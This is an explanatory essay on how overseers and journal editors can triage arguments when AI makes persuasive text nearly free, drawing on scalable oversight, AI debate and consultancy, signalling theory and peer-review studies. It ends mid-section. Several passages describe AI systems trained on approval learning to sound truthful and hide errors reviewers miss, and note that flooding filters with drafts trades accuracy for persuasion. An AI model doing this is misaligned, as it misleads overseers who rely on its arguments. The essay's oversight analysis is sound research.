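# Choosing which AI-generated arguments to examine when persuasive text is nearly free

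## What is the problem, and why look to peer review and debate?

An AI system can write a persuasive argument in seconds for very little money. Checking the argument takes longer and costs more, because either an expert has to spend hours on it or a second AI system that people already have reason to trust has to work through it. When arguments arrive faster than anyone can check them, somebody must decide which ones to examine and how closely. Triage means making that decision before examining any argument in full. An argument here is any text that gives reasons for a conclusion, such as a proof, a research paper or a case that an AI system is safe to use. It is sound if the reasons are true and support the conclusion.

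### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Much of that lead came from the quantity of text. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

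Research claims have become cheap to produce too. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year.

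Mathematics is a favourable case for checking, because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a suitably written proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI had published in August 2026 with Lean proofs. Someone still had to confirm that each formal statement meant what mathematicians meant by the original question. The statements were short, at 55.6 kilobytes against 20.6 megabytes of proof, but they contained 218 definitions written for these results, and comparing those with the standard ones takes a specialist. Kallel and El Louadi express the imbalance as two rates. A laboratory can produce claims at a rate of its budget divided by *g*, the cost of generating one claim. A field can audit claims at a rate of *H*/*a*, where *H* is the number of expert hours available and *a* is the number of hours one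 audit takes. AI has lowered *g* without changing *H*.

AI could also reduce the work of checking, but this may not restore the balance by itself. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible texts, while a better checker must still go through each text separately. Kuhle's economic model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) assumes that readers have a fixed stock of attention and can therefore verify only a fixed number of papers, so the share they verify falls towards zero as writing becomes free. The outcome reverses if the attention needed for each check falls faster than the cost of writing. The imbalance therefore depends on present costs and could change. But an AI checker needs more than computation, since its verdicts are useful only as far as people have grounds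 to trust them.

The problem arises in at least three settings. In one, an overseer, meaning a person or body, decides whether to rely on an AI system's output. AI agents already do some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) worked on faults such as deception and sycophancy, and the study used benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a repair had worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider future agents that make broader claims about safety, which no benchmark can settle. They compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

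A judge in a debate between two AI systems faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the debaters can produce more points than the judge has time to check. The third and oldest setting is peer review, where journal editors have long received more papers than their reviewers could read with care.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as providing labels, rewards or critiques that stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. They tested this on questions that a model answered better than ordinary participants but still often got wrong. Participants who could question the model in a chat, without expert help, scored about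 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with results from four people on each of two tasks, but it gave some evidence that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable source.

Debate is a method of scalable oversight that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a game for training AI systems. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Without the debate, the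 judge might not have thought of the passport. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical claim. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, as in many of the experiments by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Debate can save a judge a great deal of reading, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out in theory how much. But debate does not settle which questions are worth debating. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short even with debate, and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict so that most debates would never go to a human judge.

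In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, which is debate without an opponent, as a baseline for measuring what debate adds. The judge sees two possible answers and talks to one expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. The experimenters choose that answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

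Some researchers think the consultancy baseline makes debate look too good. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats having to defend false answers as a handicap for consultancy, and drops that requirement from its own comparison. Still, consultancy resembles an everyday situation. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. An overseer reading an AI-written report that nobody has been asked to attack is in the same position.

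### How a journal sorts papers

Peer review usually has three stages. An editor first looks over a new paper and may reject it without consulting anyone else (desk rejection). Otherwise, the editor invites outside reviewers, mostly unpaid researchers in the same field, to read it closely and report on its faults and merits. The editor then weighs the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, which may go back to the reviewers.

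Kuhle's model reduces this to a reader's three choices, which any overseer also has: to ignore a text, verify it or trust it unchecked. A journal ignores a paper by desk-rejecting it, verifies it by sending it to outside reviewers, and trusts it by accepting it on its author's reputation or giving it a lighter review. In Achim's (2026) model in *The Verification Bottleneck*, the editor also decides how deep each review should go, knowing that reviewers have limited time and give less of it when the papers they receive seem less worthwhile. Real reviewers have become harder to recruit, even as submissions grow. Achim cites data from one large submission system, where researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024.

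### False rejections, false passes and the base rate

Triage can reject a sound argument (a false rejection) or pass an unsound one on to full examination (a false pass). How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of arriving arguments that are sound.

Suppose 10,000 arguments arrive and 100 of them are sound, a base rate of 1%. A quick filter passes 80% of the sound arguments and 5% of the unsound ones.

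| | Filter passes | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 20 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Unsound | 495 (false passes) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The filter stops 95% of the unsound arguments, but only 80 of the 575 arguments that pass, or 14%, are sound. Unsound arguments were so common at the start that the 5% that get through still outnumber the sound ones by about six to one.

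The filter is still worth having. Without it, an overseer would read 100 arguments for each sound one; with it, about seven. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the general formula. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of sound arguments that pass and *u* the share of unsound ones that pass, the number of readings per sound argument is

1 + (1 − *p*)*u* / (*ps*),

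which here comes to 1 + (0.99 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.80), or about 7.2. In Kuhle's terms, verifying an argument beats ignoring it when the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the value of a correct one, exceeds the cost of the check. An overseer reading from the unfiltered pile would need a sound argument to be worth 100 times the cost of a reading. After the filter, about seven times is enough.

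Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter's quality. This filter makes the right decision on 9,485 of the 10,000 arguments, about 95%. A rule that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time but would find none of the sound arguments. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of sound arguments that a filter may lose, then look for the filter that removes the most unsound ones within that limit.

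Where to put the ceiling depends on how burdensome extra reading is. Suppose a looser filter passes 95% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound. It lets through 15 more sound arguments, but the overseer has 2,075 arguments to read, 1,500 more than before. Finding each additional sound argument therefore takes 100 extra readings, the same as picking at random from the original pile. If the overseer has time for only 200 readings, loosening the filter makes things worse, because 200 arguments chosen at random from those that pass would include about nine sound ones, compared with about 28 under the stricter filter.

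False rejections are also hard to notice. The 20 sound arguments are among 9,425 rejected ones, so someone who rechecked 500 rejections at random would expect to find about one. False passes are easier to notice because a reliable examination of the arguments that passed will reveal them. An overseer who learns only from those arguments will know a good deal about wasted reading but very little about the sound arguments the filter rejected.

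When arguments are easy to generate, these problems get worse because the base rate, the share of arguments that are sound, falls. If the number of unsound arguments rises from 9,900 to 19,900 and the number of sound ones stays at 100, the same filter passes 1,075 arguments, and the share of those that are sound drops from 14% to about 7%. The base rate also affects how to interpret the debate experiments. A judge who is right about 90% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones looks dependable when half the arguments are sound, because 90% of the arguments the judge accepts will be sound. At a base rate of 1%, only about 8% of the accepted arguments will be sound.

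### Why peer review is a useful comparison

Peer review shares the main features of the overseer's problem. Expert attention is scarce, and people who submit papers want them accepted, which gives them a reason to make weak work look strong. Journals also leave records that sometimes let researchers measure, years later, how good an early decision was. A rejected paper may appear elsewhere, and others may cite it, fail to reproduce it or find the error in it. Few records of AI oversight allow early decisions to be checked in this way.

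The comparison has limits, which the section on a triage procedure tests. Bowkis and colleagues identify two that matter for triage. First, training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, so a careful reader may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written work than in human work of the same quality. Second, scientists have had time to correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overseer who wrongly accepts an argument that an AI system is safe may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

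## What does cheap text do to the signs of a good argument?

A filter as quick as the one in the example above cannot check an argument's reasoning, so it has to rely on quality signals. These are features that readers can see at a glance and that sound arguments tend to have, such as careful prose or a close grasp of the question. They were informative largely because they took effort to produce, and AI has removed much of that effort.

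### Why a sign has to cost something

Economists call this costly signalling. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using the example of education. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see a degree. Even if the applicant learned nothing useful from it, the degree would separate able applicants from less able ones as long as the less able found it much harder to get. In general, a sign works when the reward for showing it is greater than its cost to good senders and smaller than its cost to bad ones. For example, if a job is worth $100 to every applicant, and a carefully written application takes $40 worth of effort for an able applicant and $150 worth for a less able one, only the able applicants will write one.

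A writing tool can stop careful writing from being a sign of ability, even if able applicants can still do it at a lower cost. If the cost of writing carefully falls to $20 for able applicants and $75 for the others, both groups will write carefully, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

In the notation of the earlier formula, seeing a sign multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by *s*/*u*, the share of sound arguments that show the sign divided by the share of unsound ones that do. In the example this ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, which gives the 14% in the table. A sign is useless when the ratio is one, and cheap text pushes the ratio toward one by raising *u*.

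### Job applications

The clearest measurement comes from outside science. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. The data run from January 2021 to July 2024, split at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one addressed the particular job. Click data also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

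Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, but that was enough to make proposals informative about who would do the job well.

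The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longest on tended to score lower. In the later period, scores varied more than before, but a hired worker's score no longer predicted a five-star result. The time a worker spent on the proposal still did, but employers could not see it.

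Employers partly adjusted. An extra three points had raised the chance of hiring by 30 to 40%, but later raised it by only about 10%. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the same market with uninformative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other information about ability, because workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of its variation. The simulation leaves out other changes that happened in the real market at the same time. The evidence on job results also covers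 only workers whom employers hired, so it probably understates how informative the early proposals were.

### Research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the same change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, from three large repositories. They compared the wording of each abstract with typical human and AI wording to identify AI assistance. After authors began using language models, their output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The increase was generally largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language.

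Kusumegi and colleagues then tested whether complex writing was still a sign of quality. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula based on the length of sentences and words. Their measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same pattern when they measured quality by reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

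Both measures of quality record what reviewers thought, so neither shows directly that a paper's argument was sound. Under the publication measure, authors also had at most 18 months to get a paper through review. Authors who edit AI text heavily escape detection, so the AI-assisted group includes only papers with detectable traces of AI. The study does not establish that AI use caused the reversal. The data end in June 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and can contribute much more than wording.

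The old signal also partly measured fluency in English, so a sound paper by someone writing in a second language could look weaker than it was. Cheap editing removes that disadvantage, so some of the information editors have lost was misleading.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 papers submitted to *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers with substantial AI writing accounted for nearly all of the rise. Abstracts also became harder to read, with an average Flesch score 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. After ChatGPT's release, editors' decisions varied with the score that a detection program gave each abstract for AI writing.

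| AI writing score | Papers submitted | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

This table does not show that AI-written arguments are usually unsound. Editors desk-reject papers for many reasons, including a poor fit with the journal or too small a contribution, and a paper can have either fault without containing an error. The rows also differ in who wrote the papers. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher, whatever their use of AI, and Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that authors with weak papers may turn to AI as a last resort. When they compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically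 significant. That comparison may have included too few papers to detect a modest effect, but it leaves open the possibility that authors use AI more on papers that are already weak, and that the AI does not make those papers worse.

The program also detects only wording. The team used AI to write code and to help with the prose of their own article, which they revised heavily. The program gave the article a score of 8.8%. A paper's reasoning could come mostly from a machine and its sentences from a person, or the other way round.

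AI wording could still help with triage even if it has no effect of its own. Rejecting every paper in the table that scored above 70% would have removed 10% of submissions and lost 15 (3%) of the 485 papers that editors invited authors to revise. Lowering the limit to 30% would have removed 25% of submissions and lost 11% of the 485. But authors would soon learn to disguise their text, and an overseer of AI systems could not use the rule because every argument they receive is AI-written.

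The two studies of research papers also found opposite relationships between Flesch readability scores and success. Kusumegi and colleagues treat a low score as a measure of complexity, which went with success in human writing. At *Organization Science*, papers with low scores did somewhat worse, even after allowing for AI use. A filter that relied on this score in one field could therefore favour the wrong papers in another.

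### Are more persuasive arguments less accurate?

A reader might ignore style and judge an argument by how convincing it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely persuasiveness and accuracy are related. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

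Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to give people facts and evidence. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A system with every setting chosen for persuasion would make an estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average set-up. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about three times as many true ones.

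The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Models persuaded people by making many claims, and models that tried to do this made more mistakes. A persuasive model doesn't have to be inaccurate, though, since among models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

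The 2026 experiments with elite debaters showed a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the AI systems, and about 12 when they limited the AI to human length and speed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accuracy differed widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

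Arguing for the truth may still give an advocate some advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and persuaders overall did better when they argued for the correct answer. The experimenters chose questions so that participants would start out right half the time. After the conversations, participants were right 69% of the time in the introductory rounds and 61% in the final ones. In that experiment, being convinced of an answer was therefore weak evidence that it was correct. The participants were all members of the public, and specialists reading arguments in their own field may be harder to mislead.

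### What happens to the filter

Suppose 30% of the unsound arguments in the running example now pass the filter, up from 5%, while 80% of the sound ones still pass. The filter then lets through 2,970 unsound arguments and 80 sound ones, so only 2.6% of those that pass are sound. An overseer has to read about 38 arguments to find a sound one, up from seven. An overseer with time to read 200 would expect to find five sound arguments, down from 28.

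A rise of this size can happen without any improvement in AI writing. If each draft of an unsound argument has a separate 5% chance of passing, a sender who tries seven drafts has about a 30% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). In practice, it would take more than seven drafts to reach 30%, because drafts of the same argument share faults, but extra drafts cost almost nothing. People with sound arguments can redraft too, but even if all 100 sound arguments passed, they would make up only 3.3% of the arguments that pass.

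Choosing among drafts is an established technique. In some of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had one model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For models without a developer's own training, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

People disagree about how much this matters for triage. On the optimistic view, an overseer can use a quick filter to choose which arguments to examine and still devote most of their effort to the arguments themselves. Readers have always coped with overload this way. If surface features stop indicating which arguments are good, the filter can instead use each source's past reliability, and let through a random sample of unknown sources so that newcomers have a chance of being read.

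Critics of quick filters argue that the filter gradually comes to determine the outcome. Quick filters tend to pass arguments with confident writing, conventional structure and familiar institutions behind them. When text is nearly free, these features are easier to produce than a correct argument, and people learn to write for the filter. Careful readers then see the arguments best suited to getting past it, however well they judge them. Relying on past reliability favours those who already have a record (discussed in a later section), and AI text can also flood the sample reserved for newcomers. Defenders reply that the final judgement still depends on what an argument contains, and that a flexible system need not protect established sources. The critics accept this in principle, but point out that somebody has to pay for sampling newcomers and keeping the records up to date.

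Research on peer review supports part of the critics' case. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. The controlled studies it covers show that changes in a paper's presentation can shift reviewers' judgements even when the evidence is no better, and that authors can use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to improve their scores. Testing an AI reviewer on a fixed set of papers can therefore overstate how well the reviewer will do once authors can adapt to it. Wang and colleagues found much less direct evidence about the longer run, including how authors respond after a journal changes its rules.

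The critics are right that a filter's measured accuracy will not last, so overseers need to keep measuring it. The filter is still worth using, because even when weakened it reduces the number of readings per sound argument from 100 to 38. Overseers can also look for signs that are still hard to fake. No number of drafts will produce a formal proof of a false statement that passes a reliable checker, and a prediction that later comes true is hard to produce without some understanding. Charging senders or capping their submissions could restore the limit that the effort of writing used to impose.

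### Evidence chosen by an advocate

When text takes little effort to produce, someone can also send many arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose each argument is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If a hundred such arguments are independent and nobody has selected them, together they multiply the odds of the conclusion by 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, which would overcome almost any doubt. But an AI system instructed to write a hundred arguments for a conclusion will do so whether or not the conclusion is true, so the number of arguments is not evidence for it.

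The arguments may also share a weakness. If all hundred rely on the same measurement and it is wrong, they all fail. A reader who has already taken the first into account gains very little from the other 99.

An advocate's failure to produce a strong argument can be more informative than a strong argument would be. Suppose a capable advocate would find a strong argument for a true conclusion 90% of the time and for a false one 30% of the time. Seeing a strong argument then triples the odds that the conclusion is true, while seeing only weak ones divides the odds by seven, because the advocate fails to find a strong argument for 10% of true conclusions and 70% of false ones. An overseer with little time could therefore ask for the single best argument and examine it closely. This works badly when the support is cumulative, as with many separate tests of the same system. The overseer then needs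 to know how the advocate chose which tests to report.

*Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a LessWrong forum discussion, compares several rules of thumb. One contributor would add up the arguments only when they are independent and unselected. When most arguments are noise, it is safer to go by the strongest one on each side. Taking the average is a reasonable way to judge a stranger who is trying to persuade, though a poor way to judge the conclusion. Someone who offers bad arguments along with a good one probably cannot tell the difference, and the good one may have a hidden flaw. The same contributor warned that none of these rules works well against an opponent smarter than the reader. Readers may also discount advocates too heavily, because some strong arguments are hard to find and only enthusiasts will look for them.

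The discussion began with the claim that people average the strength of arguments, so adding weak ones makes a case less convincing. Contributors supported this mostly with personal experience, and some said it didn't match theirs. The persuasion experiments suggest otherwise, at least for the public and political questions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, as if people were adding the claims up. An advocate with unlimited text can exploit adding more easily than any other rule.

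### Refusing an argument one cannot refute

An overseer will sometimes read an argument for an unlikely conclusion and find nothing wrong with it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019, edited from a 2013 post) argues that it can be right to stay unconvinced. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and found him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and after them the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other fringe historians helped, because they were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Most of them had to be wrong, so he could not rely on his own sense of conviction in that field, and he decided to trust the professors.

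Alexander gives a reason from probability theory. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then *s*/*u* is one, and finding an argument convincing should not change anyone's mind. He applies this only in fields that he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are common, and trusts his own judgement in most other cases. He also accepts that, although people who never adopt this attitude are more likely to fall for bad ideas, only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

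The experiment in which persuaders did better with the correct answer suggests that false arguments often don't sound quite as good as true ones. But a small advantage for truth helps little when sound arguments are rare. Suppose a reader finds 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones convincing. If only 1% of all arguments are sound, a convincing argument has about a 1.5% chance of being sound, so the reader would lose almost nothing by ignoring whether an argument feels convincing.

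An overseer can measure this ratio. Alexander came across rival theories by chance, but an overseer can ask an AI system to argue as well as it can for conclusions already known to be false, then record how often reviewers accept them. AI systems can readily take either side. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told models to make the most compelling case for a conspiracy theory in one condition and against it in another. If reviewers accept false conclusions about as often as true ones, the overseer should give their conviction no weight on that kind of question.

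An overseer who declines to believe an argument can still have it examined. They can leave the conclusion at its original probability and send the argument to a specialist if judging it correctly would be valuable enough to justify the specialist's time. The risk of keeping the original view also depends on what that view is. An overseer who is not persuaded by an unrefuted argument that a new AI system is safe to release can delay the release, but one who is not persuaded by an unrefuted argument that a system already in use is dangerous will leave it running.

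## How accurate is rejection without a full review?

The filter in the running example wrongly rejects 20% of sound arguments, a figure chosen only for illustration. Measured figures are available for selective journals, where editors reject most papers after a brief look. About 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* never reach outside reviewers, according to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends*. Researchers have tested such decisions by tracking how rejected papers did elsewhere and by asking different people to judge the same papers.

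### Three medical journals

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* about ten years earlier. The journals accepted 62 of them. Editors desk-rejected 722 (72%), according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), although another news report gave 772 (77%). In *Predictors of publication* (2006), Lee, Boyd and colleagues studied what appears to be the same group of manuscripts and found that editors rejected 70% outright, which fits the lower figure better.

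Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 808 eventually appeared in a journal, and Siler and colleagues counted their citations. On average, papers that editors had rejected at the desk, without sending them to reviewers, received fewer citations than papers rejected after review. Papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations on average, whether or not the journals had accepted them. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, and 12 of those were desk rejections.

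Fourteen papers are too few to show that editors were biased against exceptional work. The accepted papers made up only 7.7% of the 808, so someone picking the same number at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. If the journals had been twice as likely to accept a top paper as an average one, they would still have missed all 14 about 10% of the time, but if they had been five times as likely, the chance would have been only about 0.1%. The editors and reviewers therefore probably weren't much better than chance at recognising the very best papers, though they may have been slightly better. Editors desk-rejected 72% of all manuscripts, so about ten of the 14 would have been desk-rejected by chance.

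Siler and colleagues suggest selection methods that raise a journal's average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. An editor who wants few bad papers has reason to prefer papers that resemble past successes, but an exceptional paper may not resemble them. Luck could also explain why editors reject outstanding papers, since the most cited papers tend to describe widely used methods, and an editor can hardly predict which methods other researchers will adopt.

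### What citations leave out

Some of the 12 desk rejections may have been correct, because the editors were not trying to predict citations. In response to the study, Theodora Bloom of the BMJ said that editors there select papers for clinical impact and breadth of interest. A general medical journal may reject an excellent biotechnology paper because it has little to offer most doctors, and the paper may then do very well in a specialist journal.

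Citations also measure influence rather than soundness, since researchers may cite a paper because they use its method or because they want to dispute it. Traag (2021), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, points out that papers in prominent journals may be cited more because those journals choose citable work, or because appearing there attracts citations. The second effect would make accepted papers look better than they were, so it cannot explain why rejected papers took the top 14 places. Revision might explain some of it, because authors can improve a rejected paper before submitting it again, and the cited version may be better than the one the first editor saw.

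About 200 of the manuscripts never appeared, or changed so much that the team could not trace them. If most of these were weak, the editors did better than the citation counts suggest. But if a rejection led researchers to abandon an excellent paper, that false rejection does not show up in the citation counts.

*Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a test of desk rejection that doesn't depend on citations. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. When unusually many results fall just inside that limit, some researchers have probably tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Brodeur and colleagues found more of these marginal results in papers that editors desk-rejected than in papers they sent to reviewers. The test is imperfect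 because a marginal result can be genuine, but it comes closer to measuring soundness than citations do. The finding suggests that editors screen out some doubtful work, whether or not they notice the statistics.

### Ecology and economics

A much larger study is more favourable to editors. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals where they had previously submitted each paper, and got usable answers for 10,580 papers. They called a submission high-impact if it later earned more citations than 90% of the papers the journal published that year. At the average journal, editors were 23% as likely to desk-reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. By this measure, desk rejection separated the two groups better than the decision after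 review did. Only 3.8% of rejected papers that moved to a lower-ranked journal went on to earn more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

Some of these figures probably make the editors look more accurate than they were, because a rejected paper had to reach the first journal's standard while appearing in a journal that was usually less prominent. The survey leaves out papers that no indexed journal published. Paine and Fox expect that these were mostly weak, which would mean that editors did better than the survey shows. Only 24% of the authors they contacted replied. Both researchers were editors at journals in the study.

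Paine and Fox also report that 9.2% of rejected papers became high-impact papers in the journal that eventually published them, which they consider a low error rate. But about 10% of the papers in any journal are high-impact by their definition, so rejected papers became high-impact nearly as often as other papers did. Most rejected papers had moved to a lower-ranked journal, where a good paper stands out more easily, so this doesn't prove that the first journal was wrong. Those that went to a similarly ranked journal received 16% fewer citations than the median paper there with no earlier rejection. As at the medical journals, rejected papers did worse on average, but rejection was a poor guide to which papers would do very well.

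The ecology editors may look better partly because the top 10% of papers are easier to recognise than the top 2%. They also had to reject a smaller share of papers. The median ecology journal in the survey rejected 16%, while the medical journals rejected 94%. But selectivity can't fully explain the difference, because the more prominent ecology journals rejected more papers and were generally better at keeping the high-impact ones.

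Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, avoided two of the problems with citations. They studied about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, which desk-rejected roughly half. Their citation counts came from Google Scholar, which includes unpublished papers. They compared desk-rejected papers with papers that the same journals rejected after review, so neither group gained citations from appearing in those journals. The papers rejected after review received about 80% more citations. Reviewers' advice may have improved some of them, but a gap this large suggests that editors learn something from a quick look.

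Software can partly predict editors' desk rejections. In *Desk rejection of submissions to academic journals*, Li trained machine-learning models on submissions to one leading economics journal, which rejected 62% of them without review. Using features such as the topic, the wording of the abstract and the authors' record, the models predicted up to 72% of the decisions correctly, ten percentage points better than assuming that every paper was rejected. Editors favoured long abstracts and concrete, descriptive language. Li also found that desk-rejected papers were less likely to appear in another journal than papers rejected after review, so the decisions were not arbitrary. But an overseer who trained a filter to copy such decisions would reward wording that AI can now produce with almost no effort.

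Chen (2025), in *Why do papers get desk rejected?*, followed editors' discussions at an elite life-sciences journal that desk-rejects 60 to 70% of submissions each year. Editors were more likely to send a paper to reviewers when their discussion focused on novelty and accuracy, and when its authors had higher status (discussed in a later section). Accuracy matters as much to an overseer deciding whether a system is safe as it does to a journal, but novelty matters less, because the overseer needs a correct argument even if it is an old one.

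### How reliable is a full review?

Overseers might accept a fairly inaccurate filter if full review were not much more accurate. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested its full review process twice. In 2014 the organisers picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one, with at least three reviewers per committee. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the results for the 166 papers that completed the process in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

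| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| First committee rejects | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

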